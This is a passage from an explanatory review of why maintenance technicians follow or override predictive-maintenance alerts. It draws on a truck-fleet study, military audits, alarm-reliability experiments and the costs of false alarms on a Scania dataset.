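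Harris and Yellen think technicians learned to take comfort when a truck had no alert. But the absence of a high-severity alert lowers the risk of a breakdown only from about 1.7% to 1.4%, and nearly four out of five breakdowns came in weeks without one. Still, both risks are far below any normal repair threshold, so it is nearly always right not to repair a truck without an alert. Technicians who had been seeing danger in harmless fault codes could therefore save money by worrying less.

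Fear of blame may also have played a part. A technician who skips a repair risks criticism if the truck then breaks down, and Harris and Yellen point out that the absence of an alert gives the technician "cover" against it. In that case, the tool would reduce unnecessary repairs even if technicians learned nothing about engines from it.

### Why it can be right to leave an alert alone

The published rates make it possible to work out what a high-severity alert was worth to the person who received it. With breakdowns in 1.7% of weeks, 10,000 truck-weeks would look like this:

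| | Breakdown | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity alert | 36 | 226 | 262 |
| No high-severity alert | 134 | 9,604 | 9,738 |
| Total | 170 | 9,830 | 10,000 |

When a truck had a high-severity alert, it broke down that week only about 14% of the time. This rate, the alert's precision, is eight times the normal risk.

Harris and Yellen estimate that the average repair threshold in the same period was 11.5%. A high-severity alert therefore put the typical truck only slightly above the point at which a repair is worthwhile, and a small increase in cost would reverse the decision. Such increases were common, because the estimated thresholds had a standard deviation of 10.2 points. If they follow a bell curve, about 40% of them lie above 14%. A technician who knew only that a truck had an alert would then be right to leave it alone about 40% of the time.

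The 14% understates the risk, however, because repairs prevent breakdowns. If a technician fixes a flagged engine and it then runs all week, the table counts the alert as false, but nobody can know whether the engine would have failed without the repair. A rough correction assumes that every repair prevented any breakdown that was coming, and that technicians chose which flagged trucks to repair without regard to risk. All the breakdowns in the table would then come from the 63.4% of flagged trucks that got no repair, and the risk for an unrepaired truck would be 14% divided by 0.634, or about 22%. If technicians tended to repair the riskier trucks, the true figure is higher.

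At a risk of 22%, only about 15% of thresholds are high enough to justify leaving the truck alone. The technicians left a far larger share of trucks alone, which makes their record look worse.

In the technicians' defence, 22% is an average. One alert may be for an engine with a 5% risk and another for one with a 50% risk, and the technician can look at the readings behind each. Harris and Yellen show that these readings would matter even if the alerts were as good as a yes-or-no signal can be. An alert means the risk is above some fixed level, but the technician needs to know whether it is above this week's repair threshold. The alert is enough to justify a cheap repair, but before an expensive one the technician has to check the data to see how far above that level the risk is. If every alert had to lead to a repair, that information would go unused.

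It is still unclear how often technicians were wrong to leave an alert unrepaired, because Harris and Yellen give no separate mistake rate for flagged trucks. The overall mistake rate was low, at 1.5% of truck-weeks, but high-severity alerts were also rare. They occurred in only about 2.6% of truck-weeks and went without a repair in about 1.7%, so the overall rate could still be low even if technicians were wrong about a large share of the unrepaired alerts. Harris and Yellen do show that a fleet can leave most of its serious alerts without an immediate repair and still get most of the benefit, because so much of the benefit comes from the thousands of weeks with no alert.

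This counts against the claim that second-guessing destroys the gains from predictive maintenance. A firm that judged its technicians by the share of alerts they acted on (36.6%) would probably have called the project a failure.

### Where the study could be wrong

The most important assumption is that technicians know nothing about the risk beyond what is in the truck's data. Harris and Yellen consider this natural because the data are so rich, but it is a strong assumption about people who can hear the engine and talk to the driver. Suppose a driver reports a knocking noise that no sensor picks up, and the technician repairs the engine. Because the data show no sign of danger, the model would attribute the repair to a random cost shock that made it cheap that week, rather than to what the technician learned from the driver.

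The AUCs of 0.598 and 0.704 therefore probably understate the technicians' knowledge. The benchmark is the best that anyone could do with the sensor data, so a technician who also listened to the truck might beat it. The 85% is a share of the savings possible with that data, and nobody knows how much more the technicians' own observations could add.

The comparison between the two periods might still hold if such private information mattered equally in both. It would be less reliable if the tool changed people's habits in ways the model could not detect, for instance if technicians who had come to rely on the tool stopped walking round the trucks.

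The lack of a comparison fleet is nearly as serious. Every truck in the study got the tool at the same time, and a pandemic followed. The economists compared one autumn and winter with twenty months that began a year later. Technicians may have gained experience or left, and the later period includes more trucks. Any of these changes could have made decisions look better or worse. The 18-point response to alerts is better supported than the dollar savings because it compares the specific weeks in which the tool raised an alert with similar weeks before.

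The measured improvement in technicians' beliefs may also be overstated, because the economists had only about a quarter as many decisions from the earlier period. Estimates from less data are noisier, and a noisier estimate of what technicians believed will predict breakdowns less well, even if the technicians themselves were just as good. Some of the rise from 0.598 to 0.704 could come from this difference in data. The paper reports no margin of error for the $240.

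The saving is simulated. Both the tool and the higher repair costs should have led technicians to make fewer repairs, but the number of repairs in the records barely changed. In the model, this is possible because costs also became more variable, so there were more weeks in which a repair was unusually cheap. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the saving cannot be checked against the firm's accounts without accepting much of the model.

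The dollar figures depend on the cost of a breakdown, which Harris and Yellen could not estimate because they could infer only the ratio of repair cost to breakdown cost from decisions. They took a range of $5,000 to $10,000 from conversations with the firm, including towing, a replacement truck, late deliveries and annoyed drivers. Ordinary repair bills offer a partial check on that range. The average bill in the second period was about $730, or 7% to 15% of the assumed breakdown cost, and the estimated threshold of 11.5% is near the middle of those percentages.

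The model also assumes that every breakdown costs the same. This may describe behaviour at the firm correctly, since its managers said that neither they nor the technicians consider differences in breakdown costs when they decide. But it could still distort the estimate of the tool's benefit, because the savings on repairs come with a few more breakdowns. With the other figures unchanged, those extra breakdowns would have to average about $25,000 each, five times the assumed cost, to cancel the savings. An average that high seems unlikely, but one engine replacement of the kind Uptake's chief executive described, at $60,000 or more, would use up a year's repair savings from 200 trucks.

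The costs in the model are those technicians act on, which may differ from the firm's. The firm has given awards to technicians whose vehicles do well, so a technician who wants an award may worry about breakdowns more than the firm does. Some of the saving may also come from avoiding inconvenience, such as having to fit another truck into a full workshop. Avoiding this has value for the firm but doesn't appear on an invoice.

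### How the estimates have moved

The estimates changed as the economists revised their method. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization* (June 2023), used a neural network to estimate the technicians' beliefs and found that the tool narrowed the gap between actual and ideal costs by 79%. In October, Harris (2023) estimated that the tool saved $343 to $686 per truck per year and that better decisions could save only 5% more. The January 2024 version lowered the estimated saving by about 30%, to between $240 and $480, and raised the comparable figure for better decisions to 18%. A year later, the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Productivity and Competition Effects of AI* (2025) repeated the January 2024 figures.

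A change of this size within a few months, for the same fleet, shows the uncertainty better than any single figure. But all the versions find that the tool closed most of the gap between technicians' decisions and the best decisions the data allowed, and both the thesis and the 2024 paper attribute the whole gain to lower repair costs.

In July, Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper, along with a follow-up in progress on which workers benefit from AI. The follow-up combines the repair records with data on the technicians to find out whether the tool helps experienced technicians more than new ones. The existing results describe an average technician, so they cannot show whether those who didn't act on alerts were experienced technicians who knew their engines or new ones who hadn't learned to read the screen.

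## Why do technicians doubt predictions?

Harris and Yellen had to infer technicians' beliefs from their repairs. Other researchers have asked people directly, though usually only a handful, and more often planners and supervisors than technicians. Some of those people doubt the model. Others don't act on its predictions because they have no time, can't get the part, or would be blamed if the decision turned out badly.

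### Four conditions for acceptance

At Eindhoven University of Technology, van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022) wanted to know why maintenance decision-makers so often refuse the advice of predictive systems. For *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, they reviewed research from fields that had studied the acceptance of such systems more closely, and derived ten propositions about how people make decisions with them. They then discussed the relevance of each proposition with six experts from universities and industry. From this they identified four conditions that help people accept predictive maintenance:

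- trust between the decision-maker and the model, or the people who made it
- control over the decision process
- enough cognitive resources, meaning the attention and mental effort that the advice demands
- a sensible allocation of decisions within the organisation

Only one of the four conditions is about trust. Six experts can confirm that a condition is plausible, but they can't say how many overrides it explains.

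Companies differ a good deal in who makes maintenance decisions. Van Oudenhoven's *Behavioral Maintenance Management* describes an interview study at a private company where only planners plan maintenance and a public one where technicians can too. Planners know the schedule, while technicians can look at the machine, so the same prediction may meet different objections at the two companies. Herrmann writes that an organisation can use only AI that has proved reliable, or use less reliable AI under strict human oversight. Technicians in a plant that chooses the second option are expected to second-guess predictions.

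In 2025 van Oudenhoven and colleagues followed up with a study of how employees saw the demands and resources of their jobs before and after the introduction of predictive maintenance. Such research records how people experience their work. PrimaVera, the research consortium behind the project, offers companies a framework for recording this themselves, but warns that the framework "cannot objectively assess the quality of technology or maintenance procedures". Interviews can therefore show that a technician considers a model poor, but not whether the technician is right.

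### No time, and nobody to ask

The US military provides the largest body of official evidence, and much of it concerns workload. At one site GAO visited, maintenance staff said documenting predictive work separately took time and diverted resources from more urgent jobs. Officials expected the burden to grow at first, because skilled mechanics would have to learn the new methods and then train newer colleagues.

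The Pentagon's inspector general audited the same programmes in 2022. Officials from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps said that overburdened staff were "hesitant to conduct maintenance on something that is not broken yet" (audit quoted in The Cipher Brief). Staff were also hesitant to change preventive maintenance settings without understanding why. So they resisted predictions that called for early work or new settings.

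An explanation of the forecasts might have helped. But according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*, service personnel told the auditors that they lacked data analysts and others who could understand the algorithms behind them. A mechanic might have found nobody on the base who could explain why a gearbox had to come out.

Defense News summarized part of GAO's findings as "little buy-in among rank-and-file maintainers". That is a fair reading, but GAO interviewed officials and visited units, and did not count how many mechanics doubted the forecasts or how often they ignored them. GAO also found doubt higher up, among Army officials who still considered predictive maintenance somewhat experimental.

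Mechanics in the military services had some reason to doubt the forecasts they were being asked to trust, because nobody had established how well those forecasts worked overall. The services could point to successes, such as an Apache helicopter whose sensors detected a gearbox fault that might have led to failure within hours. But Army officials said they didn't have the data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any overall improvement. In January 2026, GAO still listed seven of its 16 recommendations as open, and six of the seven were about measuring results.

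### First impressions in five Canadian mines

People new to a prediction system may be quite willing to follow it. Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024), in *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype*, tested planning software with nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines. A CMMS, or computerised maintenance management system, stores a site's work orders and schedules. Five of the nine experts were supervisors, two managed maintenance data, one was a planner and one an assistant specialist.

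Over a video call, each participant planned a week of maintenance for an invented fleet of 17 machines, once with each of two versions of the software. One version showed fixed service dates. The other showed how many engine-hours each machine had left before it needed service, with a confidence score, and suggested which machines and jobs to prioritize. The researchers had written the predictions in advance, without using a model, and presented the system as reliable.

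Seven of the nine participants based their decisions on the suggestions without questioning them. The average score on a questionnaire about willingness to rely on the system was 4.8 out of 7. One participant wanted to test the system thoroughly before trusting it, and another found the suggestions too unclear to rely on.

Even participants who generally trusted the system tended to agree strongly that they wished they had a good way to monitor its decisions. On the questionnaire, this answer counts as a sign of low reliance, but someone with well-calibrated trust might follow the system's suggestions and still want to monitor them. When the researchers showed four ways of presenting a prediction, from just a number of hours to a graph of the machine's likely remaining life, six of the nine participants ranked the most detailed one first. Two found the graph hard to understand, and the non-supervisors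 preferred a plain-English recommendation without it.

Some participants also doubted the version with fixed service dates, rating its data as useful and plausible but less trustworthy and accurate. Robatto Simard and colleagues suspect this was because the exercise left out staffing, costs and the availability of parts, which three participants said they needed to know. If so, some of what looks like distrust of AI may be an older distrust of maintenance software that leaves out information technicians need.

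The participants' readiness to follow suggestions is weak evidence of how people would act in real mines, because no one in the study was held responsible for a broken loader. The researchers also did not score the quality of the schedules, so it is unknown whether following the suggestions was wise. They think the high confidence scores, the complexity of the task and the lack of other information may explain why so few participants questioned the system.

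### After several years with a system

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) is based on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. They could name its faults but had come to trust it anyway.

Inconsistencies in the system and frequent efforts to improve it had hindered the experts' trust. Both made the system harder for them to understand and control. This is a problem for anyone who runs a predictive maintenance system, because the obvious response to false alarms is to adjust the model. Suppose a technician has learned over a year that the alerts are reliable for bearings but not for seals. After an update, that knowledge may be out of date, and the technician has to start again, even though the new model may well be better.

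The experts also overrode correct decisions in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. They trusted the system overall, so more accuracy would not have prevented these overrides. A maintenance planner might similarly put off a repair because the only available crew has already worked two nights in a row, and the alert log would look the same as if the planner had doubted the prediction.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

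Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called the tendency to reject a model that predicts better than people do "algorithm aversion". Their participants, recruited in a laboratory and online, made forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do, and then chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

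Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made estimates, such as someone's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The effect was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm was their own judgement. Professionals who made forecasts for a living also relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

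The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Most people seem willing to take an algorithm's advice until they see it fail, though those who consider themselves experts seem less willing. The Canadian participants were experts, but they were seeing the predictions for the first time and had not yet seen any errors. Technicians who work with a live system have more reason to doubt its predictions, because they can rely on their own judgement and they see the false alarms themselves.

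Reliance didn't collapse among the logistics experts or the truck technicians, although on this account it should have after a few months of use. The technicians were still responding strongly to serious alerts more than a year after they got the tool. The difference may be that participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study faced an all-or-nothing choice between the model and a person, whereas a technician who works with a model every day can learn where it fails and rely on it for the rest.

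Later research suggests why failure predictions may be especially hard to accept. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between a wrong forecast and a very wrong one. They therefore prefer a method that has some chance of being exactly right. Suppose a model's forecasts of when a bearing will fail are always off by five days, while an experienced technician is exactly right half the time and off by 14 days the other half. The model's average error is smaller (five days versus seven), but only the technician is ever exactly right, and colleagues remember those cases. The harder failures are to predict, the less often any model can be exactly right.

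The AI label may also add to technicians' doubts. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, studied managers who adjust forecasts of how much customers will buy. The managers reacted more strongly to errors when the forecast came from AI than when it came from a traditional model with identical performance, and made larger adjustments when the AI did badly. Performance was still the main influence on their decisions. If technicians react the same way, relabelling a plant's old statistical alarm as AI may make them less forgiving of the same mistakes.

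### Do higher stakes make people more sceptical?

One might expect people to question a prediction more carefully when more depends on it. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this with 52 online participants, who diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged the pictures first alone and then with advice from an AI, which was wrong on 12 out of 40. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that a £1.50 bonus depended on their accuracy. The other group read that it was life-threatening, and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Everyone got the full £4.50 in the end.)

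The participants with more at stake took longer to decide when they had the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often. They reported about as much trust in the AI on a questionnaire as the other group did.

Under high stakes, taking longer to decide didn't help participants resist wrong advice, but the estimates don't support Johnson's stronger conclusion that people defer to it more as they spend longer deciding. The relevant cases are those in which a participant was right at first and the AI then gave wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, one standard deviation of extra thinking time roughly tripled the odds that the participant would keep the right answer. In the high-stakes group, that threefold gain is multiplied by 0.32, so the estimated effect of time was almost exactly zero.

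The participants could do little with the time except keep looking at the picture. A technician worried about an expensive machine can take a vibration reading or open the casing, so longer deliberation may be more useful in a workshop. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that technicians will be most sceptical where a mistake would cost the most. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may shift some of the responsibility onto the AI. A technician might have good reason to do that even without believing the prediction.

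### Who gets the blame

Two decisions can get a technician into trouble. One is leaving a machine alone after an alert and seeing it break down. The other is stopping production to strip a machine that turns out to be healthy. Suppose that the technician cares only about the criticism that follows, and call it v for the breakdown and u for the unnecessary repair. If the probability of failure is p, repairing leads to less criticism on average when (1 − p) × u < p × v, which means

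p > u / (u + v)

This is the technician's personal repair threshold, which may differ from the plant's. In the pump example, with a $2,000 repair and a $20,000 breakdown, a repair is worthwhile for the plant when the risk is above 10%. If a breakdown brings three times as much criticism as an unnecessary repair, the technician's threshold is 25%, so a technician who believes the risk is 20% will leave the pump running. If it brings 24 times as much, the threshold is 4%, and the technician will repair some pumps that the plant would do better to leave running. Incentives can therefore lead to too many repairs or too few, even when the technician believes the prediction.

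Whether it is worse to be criticized for an unnecessary repair or for a breakdown probably depends on the workplace. People notice an unnecessary repair the same day, because the line has stopped and the bearing that was removed is still good. If a technician skips a needed repair, the breakdown may come weeks later, on someone else's shift. But an alert leaves a record, so a breakdown that would once have been put down to bad luck can now be blamed on whoever ignored the warning. If there was no alert, the record protects the technician from blame, which is the "cover" that Harris and Yellen suspected in the truck fleet.

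Credit, like blame, can lead technicians to doubt predictions. In Maintworld's *From Firefighting to Forecasting*, a manager at Van Geloven, a company with sites in the Netherlands and Belgium, recalls that "maintenance teams were proud firefighters". They repaired breakdowns successfully but didn't necessarily think about how to prevent the next one. Everyone in the plant can see a technician restart a stopped line, but nobody is thanked for a breakdown that never happens. This is one manager's recollection, but it describes a reward that technicians lose when a prediction system prevents breakdowns.

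Rules can have the same effect as blame. US military units have had to wait for a part to break before ordering a new one, and GAO reports that the services have only begun to let them order earlier.

There is little direct evidence on blame in maintenance, and Harris and Yellen did not measure it. Robatto Simard and colleagues believe that experts want explanations before they commit to a prediction partly because they are responsible for the schedule, and a bad one can cost a mine millions of dollars. This is plausible, but their test could not show it because the test had no consequences for anyone.

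### Telling distrust from incentives

Interviews are a poor way to separate these motives, because "the model is unreliable" is a more respectable answer than "I would have got into trouble". A better method would be to ask technicians how likely they think a failure is when an alert appears, and compare their answers with what they do.

Suppose that repairing a pump is worthwhile when its risk of failure is above 10%, and that an alert is correct 27% of the time. A technician who puts the risk at 3% and leaves the pump alone either disbelieves the alert or has information that the model lacks. One who puts it at 30% and still leaves the pump alone has some other reason, such as a missing part or fear of a reprimand. Technicians' estimates would have to be confidential, because if managers could see them, technicians would have an incentive to give numbers that justified their decisions.

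A company could also change one thing at a time. In a randomly chosen half of its workshops, managers could promise that nobody will be criticised for opening a healthy machine after an alert. If technicians there repair more of the flagged machines but estimate the same risk as before, fear of blame was holding them back. In other workshops, the only change could be to show technicians how often past alerts were correct. If those technicians then give higher estimates of risk and repair more of the flagged machines, they had been holding back because they distrusted the alerts.

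Harris and Yellen's method separates technicians' beliefs from the drawbacks of a repair without an experiment. But it combines all the drawbacks into one estimated threshold, so it can't distinguish fear of criticism from the price of parts.

Few organisations seem to collect the data such a test would need. According to GAO, as of June 2022 the US Navy had evaluated how crews responded to predictive maintenance prompts on only one ship, the USS Mason. According to The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the Right Fit for Predictive Military Maintenance*, the Air Force compiles monthly figures on how many parts its staff removed because of a forecast, but these figures don't show why staff did not act on other forecasts.

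## How do false alarms change the response to alerts?

When technicians complain about false alarms, the system may be working as its owner intended. A missed failure usually costs far more than a needless check, so a company that wants to keep its costs down should accept many false alarms, even though its technicians have to respond to them.

### Why the cheapest model raises so many false alarms

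Most failure models produce a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system raises an alert. Suppose that a needless check costs F, and that a missed failure costs M more than one caught in time. The repair threshold for the failure probability p, written in terms of these two mistakes, is then

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a failure costs 50 times as much as a needless check, the company should raise an alert whenever the risk of failure is above about 2%, and most of its alerts will probably be false.

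*SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) presents sensor readings and repair records for one engine component, which the truck maker Scania does not identify, from about 33,600 trucks. A model uses each test truck's data up to a randomly chosen moment to predict how close the component is to failure. Class 0 means failure is more than 48 time steps away, class 4 means it is within the last six steps, and classes 1 to 3 lie in between. Scania's experts set the cost of a needless workshop check at 7 to 10 and the cost of a missed or late warning at 200 to 500, in unnamed units.

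Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, trained several models on these data and selected the one with the lowest cost on a separate set of trucks. On the 5,045 test trucks its mistakes cost 37,733, compared with 39,123 for the best of the earlier models they list. If every prediction other than class 0 counts as a warning, their results look like this:

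| | Within 48 steps of failure | Further away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 128 | 3,147 | 3,275 |
| No warning | 14 | 1,756 | 1,770 |
| Total | 142 | 4,903 | 5,045 |

The model catches 90% of the components that are near failure. To do so, it warns about 65% of the trucks, and only 4% of its warnings are correct.

At the experts' prices this is still a bargain. Never warning at all would cost 56,100. Giving every truck a class 4 warning would cost 49,671, which is less, because 2.8% of the trucks are near failure and the break-even risk for such a warning is about 2.5%. A truck picked at random is therefore already worth checking, and the model earns its keep by naming 1,770 trucks that the workshop can leave alone. (One of the earlier models in the comparison also cost exactly 49,671, so it had probably learned to flag every truck.)

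A workshop would find the list hard to use. With 100 such trucks, it would have to call in 65, of which two or three would have a component near failure. At two hours per truck, checking them all would take one mechanic more than three weeks. The classes hardly help the workshop decide which trucks to check first, since 3,052 of the 3,275 warnings are class 4 and only 51 of those trucks are actually within six steps of failure. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false positives turn the policy into a kind of preventive maintenance.

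The experts also set the same price for every needless check, from the first to the three-thousandth. Needless checks account for 30,951 of the model's total cost of 37,733. If each one cost 60% more than the experts assumed, perhaps because the workshops were full, the fleet would do better to ignore the list than to follow all of it.

The 4% may not match Scania's real fleet, because the company altered the repair rates before releasing the data. Every replaced component also counts as failed, presumably including some that mechanics replaced as a precaution. The warnings came from a modelling exercise, so no mechanic received them.

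*Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* chooses the threshold more directly. It replaces the five classes with two, healthy and at risk, and picks the threshold based on the same prices. A better model would raise fewer false alarms, but at prices like these, a warning would still be worthwhile once the risk reached a few percent.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured this effect in 138 undergraduates who worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to this share, so they answered roughly a quarter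 of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, while a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. Matching also takes no account of costs. A mechanic who matched the Scania model's precision would check about one flagged truck in 25, and the fleet would lose about 96% of what the warnings could save.

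Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants, most or all of them students, in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked the quality of containers as they passed, and the participants decided whether to send each one back for rework while also doing other tasks. In different groups, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the alarms were correct. The researchers varied this percentage only by changing how often bad containers appeared, and kept the detector the same.

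In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm. At 70 and 90% precision, 16 of the 21 participants answered practically every alarm. At 50% and below, 16 of the 35 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered them all. All-or-nothing behaviour was much more common than among Bliss's students. One reason may be that Manzey's participants practised with feedback, saw the system's actual error rates, and earned money for correct decisions.

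The second experiment let participants look at the raw data for a container, which took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, participants usually checked the data, and nobody ignored nearly all of the alarms. That group made correct decisions about alarms 98% of the time, compared with 82% in the group whose alarms were right 70% of the time, because people with better alarms more often skipped the check. But checking left less time for the other task, and the three groups with the least precise alarms completed about 19% less of it than the corresponding groups in the first experiment.

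Making the check take nearly twice as long had little effect, but adding a third task led participants whose alarms were 90% false to ignore most of them again. Getty and colleagues had found a similar limit for response speed. According to Manzey and colleagues, people in that experiment mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were correct, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

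Technicians can usually inspect a machine, so the experiments that allowed checking are the closer match to maintenance. They suggest that technicians will tolerate many false alarms as long as they have time to check them. But a real inspection takes much longer than eight seconds, and false alarms use up the time available for checking. A workshop following the Scania list would have to check two thirds of its trucks, which is the kind of workload under which the students gave up.

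### What happens at work

Air traffic control offers better field data than maintenance does. Controllers get an automatic conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not miss or delay more responses to the true ones, which is evidence that false alerts did not breed neglect. Controllers often acted before the alert came, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves and did not need the alert to notice a conflict.

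The result is therefore reassuring for technicians who know their machines well, but less so for those who look after hundreds of pumps and visit one only after an alert. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

Precision in real workplaces can be much worse than 53%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, which is a little circular, since an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could look like a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace, and expert reviewers classed 313 of them as false. The two true alerts were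 too few to measure whether controllers there had stopped responding to true ones.

The evidence from maintenance is mostly testimony. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, then head of the F-35 fighter programme, conceded to reporters that the aircraft sometimes alerted maintainers to faults that did not exist, as Defense Daily reported in *F-35 Program Executive Officer Defends Fighter’s Logistics System Against Congressional Criticism*. These false indications added to the maintainers' work, which is a drawback even if they keep investigating every one.

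### Trusting the silence

The absence of an alert also gives information, so alarm researchers distinguish two responses to an alert system. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when there is an alert and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is none. Reliance usually has a broader meaning that covers both.

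In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. If a system raises many false alarms but never misses a failure, people can fully trust its silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether they do. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred on a screen while watching for failures on a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had 80 trials, 40 of them with a failure. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also went off falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 failures.

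Students with the perfect alarm took 0.42 seconds on average to report a failure, and those without an alarm took 0.82. The group whose alarm missed failures, and so was nearly always silent, took 0.88 seconds, about as long as the group without an alarm. The group with false alarms took 1.91 seconds. They also did worse on the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, even though they could safely have ignored the gauge then, since their alarm never missed a failure.

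Dixon and colleagues suggest that obvious and annoying false alarms reduce trust in the whole system, including trust that no alarm means no problem. They also consider that frequent alarms may simply have distracted the students, or that the students may have looked at the gauge early so they could judge the next alarm faster. Looking early would have been sensible, since nine out of ten trials had an alarm and 44% of the alarms were false. The researchers doubt this second explanation because these students took longer to decide and made more mistakes.

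In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that distrust of alarms did not spread to the system's silence. Even when up to 90% of alarms were false, participants left nearly every container alone when the system was silent. In the second experiment, where participants could check, they were very sensitive to misses. They hardly ever checked when silence was right 98% of the time, but checked about 40% of the silent cases when it was right 93% of the time.

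False alarms did more harm than misses in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, but this may not be true in a plant. The students could find a missed failure by checking the gauge, which delayed them by about a second. A plant may learn of a missed failure only when the machine stops. Still, false alarms could reduce the benefit of predictive maintenance if they make technicians doubt that no alert means no problem. In Harris and Yellen's truck fleet, most of the benefit came from technicians leaving alone the trucks that had no alert.

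### Distrust that fits and distrust that spreads

Technicians who respond less after a run of false alarms are often acting rationally on what they have learned about the alerts' precision. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, ignoring a true alarm and answering a false one carried the same penalty, so the best-paid strategy was to ignore every alarm that was less than 50% likely to be true. When only 10% of alarms were true, students who ignored them all, the most extreme cry-wolf effect, were right 90% of the time and earned the most. Those who answered only some of the alarms responded to about 20% of them and were right only about 74% of the time.

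In a workshop, a needless check and a missed fault seldom cost the same. A mechanic who accurately believes that a Scania warning has a 4% chance of being correct should still check the truck at the experts' prices. If the workshop is so full that each needless check costs twice the experts' price, the same mechanic would be right to skip a typical warning. To get technicians with accurate beliefs to respond to more alerts, a company has to make checks cheaper or alerts better, because telling them to trust the system would mean asking them to believe something false.

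Distrust becomes a mistake when it spreads to alerts that are accurate enough to act on. Suppose a plant's bearing alerts are correct 60% of the time and its seal alerts 5% of the time, and a repair is worthwhile when the alert has more than a 20% chance of being correct. Technicians should act on the bearing alerts and ignore the seal alerts. If they start ignoring bearing alerts after a month of many false seal alerts, the plant loses money, even though the bearing alerts are as accurate as before.

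The plant should check what technicians see on the screen before blaming them. If bearing and seal alerts appear as the same red light and arrive in equal numbers, a red light is correct 32.5% of the time. Technicians who treat all red lights alike are then making reasonable use of the information they have. They may also skip bearing alerts because they have spent the afternoon on seal alerts. A plant could separate these causes by recording responses to each type of alert and comparing weeks with similar workloads.

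### One threshold for looking and another for repairing

A single alert threshold forces one signal to serve for several decisions. Take the plant with 100 alerts again, where a planned repair costs R = $2,000, a breakdown costs B = $10,000, and a fully reliable inspection costs I = $300. Let s be the share of failing machines that break down before anyone inspects them. An inspection is better than doing nothing when

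p > I / ((1 − s) × (B − R))

The earlier condition for checking before a repair, solved for p, shows that an immediate repair is better than an inspection when

p > (R − I) / (R + s × (B − R))

| Cheapest response | No machine fails while waiting | A quarter of failing machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Risk below 3.75% | Risk below 5% |
| Inspect | 3.75% to 85% | 5% to 42.5% |
| Repair at once | Above 85% | Above 42.5% |

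If the only alert were set at the repair threshold of 20%, nobody would inspect a machine with a 10% risk, although it is well worth a $300 inspection. A machine with a 30% risk might get a $2,000 repair when an inspection would have been enough. The table also shows that the best bands depend on how busy the crew is.

Graded alerts, which alarm researchers call likelihood alarms, show which band a machine is in. Manzey and colleagues recommend them when people cannot check an alarm, and report that earlier experiments found that people in that situation made much better decisions with them. The benefit is less certain for technicians who can open the machine to check. But the truck technicians responded more than three times as strongly to high-severity alerts as to medium ones, so people who work with graded alerts seem to tell the grades apart.

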